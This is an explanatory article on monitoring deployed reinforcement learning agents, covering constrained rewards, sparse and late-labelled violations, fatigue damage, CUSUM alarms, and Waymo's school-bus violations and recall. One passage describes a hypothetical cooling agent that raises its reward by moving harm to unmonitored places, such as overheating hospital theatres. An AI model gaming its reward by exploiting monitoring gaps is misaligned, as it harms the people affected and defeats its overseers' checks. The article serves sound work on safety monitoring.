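# Monitoring Safety Violations and Reward in Deployed Reinforcement Learning Agents

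## How a deployed agent's reward and constraints differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers have used it to steer simulated cars, balance walking robots and run the cooling plants of large buildings. A program that controls real equipment needs monitoring after its release because its performance may decay as machines age and conditions change, and because it may push the equipment past a safety limit. Performance is usually easier to monitor, because the program receives a score at every step, while a well-run plant may exceed a given limit once a month or less.

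### The agent and its reward

The program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each *step*, the agent receives observations, such as temperatures and flow rates, and picks an action, such as a new setting for a pump. The environment then changes and yields a *reward*, a number the agent is trained to maximise. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions.

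An *episode* is a stretch of steps with a beginning and an end, such as one attempt by a robot to cross a room. A cooling plant runs continuously, so its operators have to divide its running time into episodes, such as days or weeks. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Reward over a short period is a poor guide to return. For example, a plant that chills extra water before a hot afternoon loses reward in the morning but may make up for it later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with long-run value first among its practical pitfalls.

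*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. (A chiller plant cools the water that is used to cool a building's air.) The team came from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, and its reward was the negative of the energy the plant had used in those five minutes. In three-month tests, it used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

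In a simpler, hypothetical plant, the agent makes a decision every 5 minutes, or 288 steps a day, and earns reward for the energy it saves. The water leaving the plant must stay below a temperature limit. While the plant is healthy, the water exceeds the limit on average once in 10,000 steps, or about every 35 days. After a fault, this rises to once in 1,000 steps, or about every 3.5 days.

### Constraints and the cost budget

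The temperature limit is a *constraint*, which the system must respect even if breaking it would earn more reward. A *violation* is an event in which the system breaks the constraint. The record contains a 1 for a violation and a 0 otherwise.

Designers could include the limit in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each violation, but then somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a violation is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such figures from the people who ran the buildings. They also found it impossible to guarantee that future sensor readings would stay within a strict limit. Their agent had 24 limits on readings, and they accepted a small amount of violation.

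The usual alternative keeps reward and limits apart. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop just described: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second output, the *cost signal* c_t, which is often simply 1 at a step with a violation and 0 at every other step. The task becomes

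maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t]  subject to  E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, and d is the budget. The cost may have its own discount factor, and a system with several limits has a cost signal and a budget for each.

This formula allows some violations unless d is zero. In *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on a benchmark system of three liquid tanks, with a cost of 1 whenever the output strayed too far from its target. They interpret d as the permitted rate of violation, with d = 0 requiring the output to stay within tolerance at all times.

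Research benchmarks often set the cost limit well above zero. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), who present *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks, still describe a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted form of constraint. They call a policy safe when its average cost per episode, measured over 128 test episodes, is below 25. Several of their cost signals are binary, so a robot that breaks its limit on 24 steps of every episode still counts as safe. That threshold may be sensible for comparing algorithms, but it would be a strange safety standard for a deployed system such as a boiler.

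The budget d also limits only the average across runs, so a single run may far exceed it. Measuring the true average would take infinitely many runs, so experimenters can only estimate it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

### What a constraint can limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a constraint. For monitoring, the most important differences are between a limit on average cost, a limit on the probability of any violation during an episode, and a limit that must hold at every step.

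A limit on probability suits cases where a single violation would be a disaster. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode must stay below a set figure. A budget on the average number of violations also limits this probability, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number. For example, a plant that averages no more than 0.03 violations a day has at most a 3% chance of a violation on a given day.

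The average number of violations per day does not determine how many days contain one. The healthy hypothetical plant averages 0.0288 violations a day. If they occur singly and independently, about 2.8% of days contain a violation. If they occur in hour-long runs of 12 steps, the average is the same, but only about one day in 417 contains a violation. Under a rule that at most 1% of days may contain a violation, the plant with scattered five-minute violations would fail and the one that overheats for an hour at a time would pass. Under a budget on the average, both would get the same result. Mestres and colleagues show that a cumulative budget can imply a probability limit if the cost is suitably chosen, but the two are not equivalent.

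With a 0-or-1 cost, a limit at every step is the strictest constraint, because a policy that never violates it meets every budget. With a graded cost, a policy can meet the limit at every step and still exceed a budget on the total, or the reverse. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees by which the water exceeds its target, and the limit is one degree at any step. A plant that stays half a degree over all day never breaks the limit but accumulates a large total cost. A plant that goes three degrees over for a single step breaks the limit but adds little to the total.

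*MDPO* (2026), a paper on dexterous control, states that the policies meeting a cumulative limit and those meeting a per-step limit form overlapping sets, and that in general neither set contains the other. Meeting the per-step limit guarantees meeting the cumulative one if the per-step ceiling is at most (1 − γ) times the cumulative budget, because a constant cost of that size, discounted and summed forever, equals the budget. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5, the ceiling can be at most 0.05 for this guarantee to hold.

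### How an average hides an unsafe region

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object to expected-cost constraints because they allow any particular state to be unsafe as long as the average cost stays within the limit. The average also doesn't show which states are unsafe.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant sets a budget of 0.03 violations a day. The healthy plant complies, averaging 0.0288. But suppose all its violations fall in the hottest weather, which covers 1% of its steps, or about fifteen six-hour afternoons a year. The overall rate of 1 violation in 10,000 steps then becomes 1 in 100 on those afternoons. Six hours hold 72 steps, so each hot afternoon averages 0.72 violations, 24 times the daily budget. If the violations are independent, about half of those afternoons have at least one.

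Limiting the average chance of a bad day over the whole year is no better here, because seven or eight bad days in 365 is about 2%. The constraint has to hold separately for hot afternoons.

Ma and colleagues propose something similar, a constraint on the expected cost from each starting state, but exempt states that no policy could make safe. In their emergency braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will hit it whatever the agent does. Violations from such states provide little information about the policy, though they may provide a good deal about how the system got there.

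The records of a running plant should therefore not pool all violations into a single count. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, during training and afterwards. The hot afternoons are a reason to split the counts by operating condition as well, although each count then holds even fewer events.

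### Runs of consecutive violations

A total also doesn't show whether violations were consecutive or spread out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises cumulative cost for this reason. It compares two paths of a simulated agent that must approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stay in the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. The paper argues that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, which is plainly true of warm water in a hospital but less obviously true of a collision.

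Eckel and colleagues use a measure called the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. For each trajectory (the record of one run), they divide the length of the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost by the length of the trajectory. They take the largest value in each batch of trajectories the agent collects, then average over batches. In their experiments, they split training into thirds and averaged only the worst tenth of the batches in each third.

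The clearest result comes from the hardest level of the circle task, where episodes last at most 50 steps. Two training algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11 over the whole of training, meaning a violation on 11% of steps. In the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which correspond to unbroken violations of 10 and 25 steps in a full-length episode. CPO collected ten trajectories per batch and WCSAC one, and the maximum of ten tends to be higher than a single value, so the comparison, if anything, favors WCSAC.

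These figures are averages over only three training runs. A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. CPO finished training with an average cost of 8.28 per episode against a budget of 5, while WCSAC finished at 0.01. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had one of the lowest EMCC values on this level because it had learned to cross the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Eckel and colleagues therefore interpret EMCC together with expected cost.

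They also designed the metric for training. Its idea is easier to apply to a plant in service than its formula, because dividing by the length of an episode means little when the operators chose that length. The longest violation in minutes is more useful there.

### Why reward is dense and violations are sparse

The hypothetical plant produces 288 rewards a day. This signal is *dense* because each reward carries some information about how the plant is doing. The plant's cost signal is *sparse*, with about 10,000 zeros and a single 1 in 35 healthy days.

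Neither a person reading the log nor a system learning from it can tell from a cost of zero how close the agent came to the limit. Water five degrees below the limit and water a hundredth of a degree below it both get a zero. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* that in practice a supervisor, human or automatic, stops a run at the first unsafe step, so each unsafe run supplies one label. When they trained a network on such labels to predict future cost in simulated motorway driving, it put all the cost at the final unsafe position and predicted almost none elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously close to others.

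Good training makes the shortage worse, because an agent that learns from its violations commits fewer of them and leaves less evidence of how it fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, while versions from earlier in training fell more often. Random testing on as many episodes as the training had used could therefore find only a few falls, or none. Their general rule is that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If violations at the hypothetical plant became ten times rarer, at one in 100,000 steps, the average wait for one would grow from 35 days to 347.

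The agent that Luo and colleagues built predicts whether each candidate action will push a sensor reading past its limit, and discards the actions that will. Apart from cases where the limits were too tight for any controller to meet, the remaining violations are largely ones the prediction model failed to predict.

### When nobody can compute the reward

Some rewards can be computed only in training, so the dense signal is not always available after deployment. Zaccaria and colleagues rewarded their controller for helping to identify faults in the tank system, and computed the reward from the gap between the estimated fault and the true one. The designers know the true fault in simulation because they put it there, but nobody knows it on a real system, so the reward cannot be computed.

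Some agents can see their reward only in areas fitted with instruments. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies such settings, including those where some rewards may never be visible. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes unobserved rewards from sparse ones, which are usually zero but are still observed. Violations can also go unobserved if no sensor covers the place where they occur, and a poorly designed log will record the missing value as a zero.

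Energy meters make reward relatively easy to measure in cooling plants, but a reward for energy *saved* still requires an estimate of what the plant would otherwise have used. Luo and colleagues estimated this by alternating days between the agent and the old controller, discarding two hours of data after each handover, and comparing hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. If the agent then runs the plant every day, there are no new comparison days and the estimate goes out of date.

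### Monitors, false alarms and delay

A *monitor* is a procedure, separate from the policy, that observes the running system and raises alarms. Its designers usually set its thresholds from *reference data*, which are records of the agent running under conditions known to be normal. The *false alarm rate* is the number of alarms per unit of operating time when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time from a change in the system to the alarm. Lowering the false alarm rate generally lengthens the detection delay, and vice versa.

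The simplest monitor for the hypothetical plant sounds an alarm at every violation. On a healthy plant, this happens about every 35 days. Those alarms are false in the sense just defined, even though the water was too warm, because the plant is behaving as it always has. After the fault, the average delay before an alarm is 3.5 days. The operators could make false alarms rarer by waiting for two violations within some fixed period, but the average delay would then rise to at least 7 days.

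The plant produces about 2,000 rewards in those 7 days, so a monitor on the reward could react much sooner if the fault changes the reward. But a fault may leave the reward unchanged, or even raise it while violations become more frequent. This can happen when a fault lets the water temperature drift upwards, because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

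## Why some violations are seen only after the damage

A violation count can warn an operator only if someone records violations before the harm occurs. Often nobody does, because the harm comes with the first violation, no instrument detects the violation, or the danger grows for months while every reading stays within its limit. In these cases, the reward and the violation log both look normal until the damage has happened or is hard to avoid.

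### When the first violation is the accident

The hypothetical plant can exceed its water temperature limit for a few minutes and keep running, but it can't recover from violating some other limits. Inside a chiller, water transfers heat through metal tubes to cold refrigerant. If the water flows too slowly, it can freeze and burst the tubes, which may put the chiller out of service for months.

Slower pumping also saves electricity, so an agent rewarded for saving energy has a reason to reduce the flow, and its reward rises gradually as it does. The violation log records a 0 at every step until the tubes burst, then a single 1, and the run ends. Just before the accident, the log looks the same as that of a plant that never came close to freezing, though the flow meter would have shown the difference.

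Even a long log with no accidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of freezing rises tenfold, from one in a million per step to one in 100,000. A 30-day month has 8,640 steps, so the chance of a month without an accident falls only from about 99% to 92%.

The problem hardly arises in training. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained could fall repeatedly, so they could measure how often it fell. The owner of a single chiller has only one burst to learn from, and by then the machine is broken. A company with several hundred similar chillers can pool its records so that the operators of the others can learn from that burst. But it has to keep the broken machine in the statistics, because a report on only the machines still in service would show no violations.

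### When no sensor measures the limited quantity

The water temperature limit exists to keep a building cool, but the plant's thermometer is on the pipe where the water leaves the plant. Suppose the building is a hospital, and the agent learns to save energy by slowing the pumps that send water to the upper floors. The water still leaves the plant at the right temperature, but too little of it reaches the operating theatres at the top, and they overheat. The log records no violations and the reward goes up, so nobody knows about the problem until the surgeons notice the heat.

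An older controller with a fixed pump speed would never have found this saving. A learning agent tries many ways of running the plant and keeps the ones that increase its reward, including those that move the problem to a place without a thermometer. The better the agent is at maximising reward, the more likely it is to find such a gap in the monitoring.

The obvious remedy is to install a thermometer in the theatres. Until they have one, the log should show a blank for theatre temperature rather than a zero. An inaccurate sensor leaves a similar gap, which is harder to notice because the log contains a plausible number.

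### When the label comes late

Some quantities have no instant test. Large cooling plants release heat through cooling towers, where the warm water can breed *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. The standard test grows the bacteria from a water sample and takes about ten days. In mild weather, an agent could save energy by leaving one of two towers idle for weeks with water standing in it.

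If operators sample every 30 days, a tower that goes over the bacterial limit just after one sample will stay over it for about 40 days before anyone knows. The average wait is about 25 days. Throughout the wait, the reward includes the energy saved, and the log contains either zeros or the last clean result.

Slow complaints have the same effect. Suppose the hypothetical plant had no thermometer on its outgoing water, and its operators learned of warm water only from complaints that took 14 days to reach them. After the fault, violations occur about every 3.5 days. The first complaint would arrive 17.5 days after the fault on average, and about five violations would have occurred by then.

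Late labels also bias the most recent part of the log. If labels arrive 14 days late, the last two weeks never show any violations, so an operator who compares them with the two weeks before will see an improvement that has not happened. To avoid this mistake, operators can record both when each violation happened and when its label arrived, then use those dates to work out how long labels usually take and treat recent counts as incomplete. The delay also makes it harder to train a system to predict violations.

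### When feedback control hides a growing fault

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts the equipment to close the gap. Most industrial controllers include *integral action*: they keep adjusting as long as any gap remains. Once the system settles, the gap is zero, however much effort it took to close. A fault that weakens the equipment therefore barely shows in the controlled quantity, although it changes how hard the equipment has to work.

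Suppose a pump pushes water through a heat exchanger, and the cooling is proportional to the pump's speed multiplied by the condition of the exchanger. A clean exchanger needs the pump to run at 60% of full speed. Dirt then builds up and removes 2% of the exchanger's original capacity each week. After w weeks the required speed is

u = 0.6 / (1 − 0.02w)

which is 75% after ten weeks and 100% after twenty. Until then the controller holds the water at its target. If it raises the pump speed by ten percentage points an hour for each degree of error, the water never drifts by more than about 0.002 degrees. In week 21 the pump is already at full speed and cannot compensate further, so the water starts to warm.

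If hot weather increases the building's cooling needs by 20%, the pump reaches full speed sooner, in week 14. The first violations will therefore probably come during a hot spell, and the operators may blame the weather.

The reward falls before the harm occurs, but only by a small amount. The power a pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so it uses nearly twice as much at 75% speed as at 60%. If the pump accounted for 5% of the plant's electricity at the start, the plant's total use has risen by about 5% in ten weeks, which a change in the weather could easily hide. If the controller opens a valve instead of speeding up a pump, the reward may not change at all.

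The compensation can come from a conventional controller beneath the agent or from the learned policy, since both respond to the measured temperature. In either case, the pump speed is the clearest evidence. An operator who plotted it against the cooling load would see it rising from the first few weeks.

### When wear builds up within the limits

*Fatigue* is the growth of cracks in a material under repeated loading, even when each load is far too small to break it. Engineers often estimate it with the Palmgren–Miner rule. If a part would survive N_i cycles of a given size before failing, each such cycle uses up 1/N_i of its life. The total damage is

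D = Σ n_i / N_i

where n_i is the number of cycles of size i so far, and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. For welded steel, N falls roughly with the cube of the size of the stress, so doubling the stress makes each cycle about eight times as damaging.

Suppose the temperature of a welded pipe in the plant must never swing by more than 10 degrees in one cycle. The old controller put the pipe through 48 swings a day of 4 degrees each. If the weld can survive 1.6 million swings of that size, it would have lasted about 91 years. The agent follows electricity prices more closely and puts the pipe through 96 swings a day of 8 degrees each. The weld can survive only 200,000 of these, so it will last less than six years. The agent earns more reward than the old controller, and because it never breaks the 10-degree limit, the log will show no violations when the weld cracks.

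The rule is approximate. It ignores the order of the loads, and real parts can fail well before or well after D reaches 1, but it can still reveal a sixteenfold increase in the rate of damage. It needs only a record of the pipe's temperature and a way to split an irregular record into separate cycles. Engineers have a standard procedure for this, called rainflow counting.

A designer could constrain accumulated damage by setting the cost signal to 1/N_i for each swing and the budget to the damage the owner will accept. But many algorithms discount future costs. With γ = 0.99 and 288 steps a day, damage a day ahead counts for about 6% as much as the same damage now, although the crack grows just as much. The constraint should therefore add up damage without discounting.

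### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Late discovery also affects companies that record a great deal. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software in simulation. The software also learns from records of real driving, and a separate layer in the car checks the paths it proposes. No published finding links the school-bus violations to the use of reinforcement learning.

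Every US state requires cars in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

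Waymo's own monitoring identified an event on 22 September that the company later judged to be the first known case. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The decision came about six weeks after wide deployment, which is quick for a rare violation.

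In Austin, Texas, the school district's cameras had recorded violations by Waymo's self-driving cars since the first week of classes in August, but its bus drivers had reported none. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police chief as saying that the district discovered the violations when a case in Atlanta prompted it to review its footage. The same case led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the filing that opened the investigation, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The regulator thought earlier cases were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

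In a letter dated 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It had learned of three of them in the previous two days. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the 19 to 14 November, so the district learned of those three at least four days after they happened.

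The district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the correction that day and finished on 17 November, so those five violations cannot show whether it worked. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

Waymo linked 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault behind the recall. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city in a count that began in May, before the faulty release existed. Austin's count began in August, before most cars had that release. Some of the early violations may therefore have had another cause, which a single total would hide.

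### Violations after the remedy

Four or five of Austin's 24 violations by mid-January came after the 17 November remedy. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the total, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

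Violations continued after the remedy, but the numbers are too small to tell whether it had reduced them. Holidays left roughly five school weeks between 17 November and mid-January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have expected seven or eight violations in that time. Even if the rate had not changed, there would have been about a 24% chance of five or fewer violations and a 13% chance of four or fewer.

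The violation of 12 January had yet another cause. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly, before any other vehicle, and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Waymo's car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus. Someone who saw only a log of the violation would have blamed the driving software.

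On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the totals confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

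That majority is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems, because the period after the remedy was much longer and the fleet was driving more. By June 2026, Waymo's cars were covering more than four million miles a week. If they averaged two million miles a week over the nine weeks between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the remedy, and three million over the 35 school weeks after it, they drove 18 million miles before the remedy and 105 million after. With the same number of incidents in each period, the rate per mile would have fallen by 83%. The fall would be smaller if NHTSA's count started earlier or stopped before November 2026. Even a large fall could leave the remedy inadequate if it was meant to stop the behaviour entirely.

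According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and police who decide to act. The first known case in Waymo's recall report led to no citation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suspects that many more violations have gone unrecorded where school buses have no cameras. This is plausible, but nobody can estimate the number from citations alone.

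### Crash rates over the same period

Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, across 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Its previous update put the figure at 92%. Both figures can be accurate while the cars keep passing school buses. Waymo knows of no collision in the cases behind the recall, so a crash count would not include them.

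Even crash counts are weak evidence about the rarest types of crash, because there are so few to count. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes either. Waymo claims statistical significance in Atlanta only for more common crashes, those with any injury or an airbag deployment.

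Waymo also believes that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Blad quotes its chief safety officer as saying in January that the cars safely navigated thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Human drivers break this law often, about 42 million times a year by one survey-based estimate. FOX 7 Austin reports that the Austin district responded with a different comparison, saying that about 98% of the drivers who received a stop-arm violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. But it identifies a real difference, because a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it and will recur until someone changes the software.

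### What to record

NHTSA's questions to Waymo are a good starting point for a violation log. In a letter of 3 December 2025, the regulator asked for the software version, place and time of each incident, the date somebody reported it, and how Waymo first learned of it (NHTSA, 2025). It also asked for information about requests for remote help, video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

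The hypothetical plant could keep a similar log.

| What to record | Example from the plant |
|---|---|
| A separate count for each constraint, with the time at risk | Outgoing water, theatre temperature, tower bacteria; hours of operation for each |
| Two times for each event | When the water exceeded the limit; when the operators found out |
| Severity | Highest temperature and minutes over the limit |
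| Near misses | Water within half a degree of the limit; pump above 90% of full speed |
| Interventions | Manual overrides and automatic shutdowns, with the reason |
| Raw data around each event | Sensor readings and settings before and after, with the software version |
| Independent labels | Hand-held thermometer checks, laboratory samples, complaints from the wards |

Violation totals can mislead because they ignore the time at risk. Waymo's cars had roughly 1.5 known violations per million miles in Austin and 1.7 in Atlanta, although Austin recorded 24 violations by mid-January and Atlanta nine by the end of the month. These rates are based on the 15.8 million miles or so that Waymo had driven in Austin and the 5.4 million in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. They are rough because the mileage includes months outside the two counts, but they don't indicate that the cars drove worse in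 Austin. The number of stopped buses the cars met would be a better denominator than mileage.

The log should record interventions separately because they can prevent violations that would otherwise appear in it. If an operator takes over whenever the water comes within a tenth of a degree of the limit, the agent may have no recorded violations however badly it runs the plant. An increase in overrides would reveal the problem. As the answer from Michigan shows, people can also cause violations, so the log should include what the operator saw and did.

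Most systems cannot store every raw reading forever. A common solution is to keep recent data in a rolling store and permanently save a portion of it when an event occurs. The rolling store has to keep data for longer than the slowest label takes to arrive. If a bacterial result arrives 40 days after a problem began, a store that keeps only a week of data will no longer have the readings from when it started. Saving some randomly chosen periods of normal operation also helps, because engineers can compare the events with them.

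Independent labels are the hardest item to get right. Waymo uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving in its fleet's records. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driver are built on the same underlying model, according to Waymo's 2025 account of its technology, so they may share some blind spots. They may also lack the same data. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign on the Atlanta bus were not visible to its car, according to NewsNation. If so, no analysis of that car's camera footage could have found them, though a camera on the bus had a better view.

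Two independent sources also let operators estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the plant's own log contains 12 incidents of overheating, the wards' complaints report 10, and 6 appear in both. The log recorded 6 of the 10 incidents that the wards noticed, or 60%. If it recorded 60% of all incidents, there were about 20 in total. The two sources together contain 16, so about 4 appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that incidents in one source are no more likely than the rest to appear in the second. If both sources tend to include the same obvious cases, such as the longest spells of overheating, the true number of missed incidents is higher than the estimate.

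## Setting an alarm on the reward

A reward every five minutes gives a monitor plenty of data, but most changes in the reward are harmless. A warm evening or a public holiday can change the reward more than a fault does. The monitor therefore has to add up weak evidence over many steps without raising an alarm at every short run of low rewards. The standard way to do this is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

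### How the cumulative-sum test works

CUSUM needs two probability distributions for the reward: f₀, which describes the healthy system, and f₁, which describes the system after the change that the operators want to detect. Each new reward x receives a score, called the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The score is positive if the reward is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if it is less probable.

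Suppose the hypothetical plant normally saves 20 kilowatt-hours per step, with a standard deviation of 4, and its rewards follow a normal distribution. The operators want to detect a fall of half a standard deviation, to 18. The score simplifies to (19 − x)/8, so a reward of 16 scores +0.375 and a reward of 24 scores −0.625.

The monitor adds each score to a running total W and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

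W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. Starting from W = 0, successive rewards of 16, 14, 24 and 26 would bring W to 0.375, 1, 0.375 and 0.

The reset lets the monitor detect a fall in reward without a long delay. On the healthy plant the average score is −1/8, so without the reset the total would be around −13,000 after a year. After the fall in reward the average score is +1/8, so the total would take another year to climb back to zero.

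### Information per step and detection delay

The average score after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

D is the average evidence of the change per step, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For normal rewards whose mean falls by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. A fall of half a standard deviation gives D = 0.125.

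The total climbs by about D per step after the change, so it reaches the threshold in about b/D steps. In their survey of the field, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set b to the logarithm of the desired number of steps between false alarms. This gives

delay ≈ log(steps between false alarms) / D

The formula is a first-order result, meaning its percentage error shrinks towards zero as false alarms become rarer. To the same order, no other test with that false alarm rate has a shorter delay.

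If the operators accept one false alarm a year, or one in 105,120 steps, the threshold is 11.56. The delay is then 11.56/0.125, or about 93 steps, which is under 8 hours. On average, the first violation occurs 3.5 days after the fault.

| Fall in average reward | Information per step | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 31 hours |
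| 0.1 | 0.005 | 8 days |

Halving the fall in reward quadruples the delay. Reducing false alarms adds much less, because the delay grows only logarithmically with the time between them. Going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years adds about 18 steps, or an hour and a half, to the 93-step delay.

The 93-step delay is slightly pessimistic. A threshold of 11.56 guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms, but the true average is about 14 years by Siegmund's approximation, a more exact formula. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses this approximation for its simplicity, and *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small changes. By the same formula, a threshold of about 8.9 would give one false alarm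 a year and a delay of about 68 steps.

CUSUM detects a fall in reward quickly because it accumulates evidence across observations. The older Shewhart chart tests each observation separately. If set to give one false alarm a year, it would take about six weeks to detect a fall of half a standard deviation, because a single reward low enough to trigger an alarm would be rare even after the fall.

The operators also have to choose in advance what size of fall the test is tuned to detect. A test tuned for a fall of half a standard deviation would take nearly four months to detect a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation, while one tuned for that smaller fall would take about 8 days. It therefore makes sense to tune the test for the smallest fall that would justify sending an engineer, or to run two tests side by side.

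### Why correlated rewards cause false alarms

These figures assume that each reward is independent of the one before. In a real plant, a warm front that lowers the reward at noon is probably still lowering it five minutes later. CUSUM counts each low reward as new evidence, even though they all have the same cause.

If the correlation between neighbouring rewards were 0.5 and halved with every further step between them, the healthy plant would have a false alarm every few days at a threshold of 11.56, instead of once in 14 years. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) found that stronger positive correlation also shortens the time between false alarms in a variant of CUSUM.

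If the correlation has a known, simple form, designers can build it into the test. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) does this for the pattern just described, which statisticians call a first-order autoregressive process. The score then depends on how far each reward is from the value predicted from the previous one. This restores the intended false alarm rate, but because the plant's rewards are correlated, each step carries only a third as much information about a lasting fall. The delay in detecting a fall of half a standard deviation rises from 93 steps to about 278, or 23 hours.

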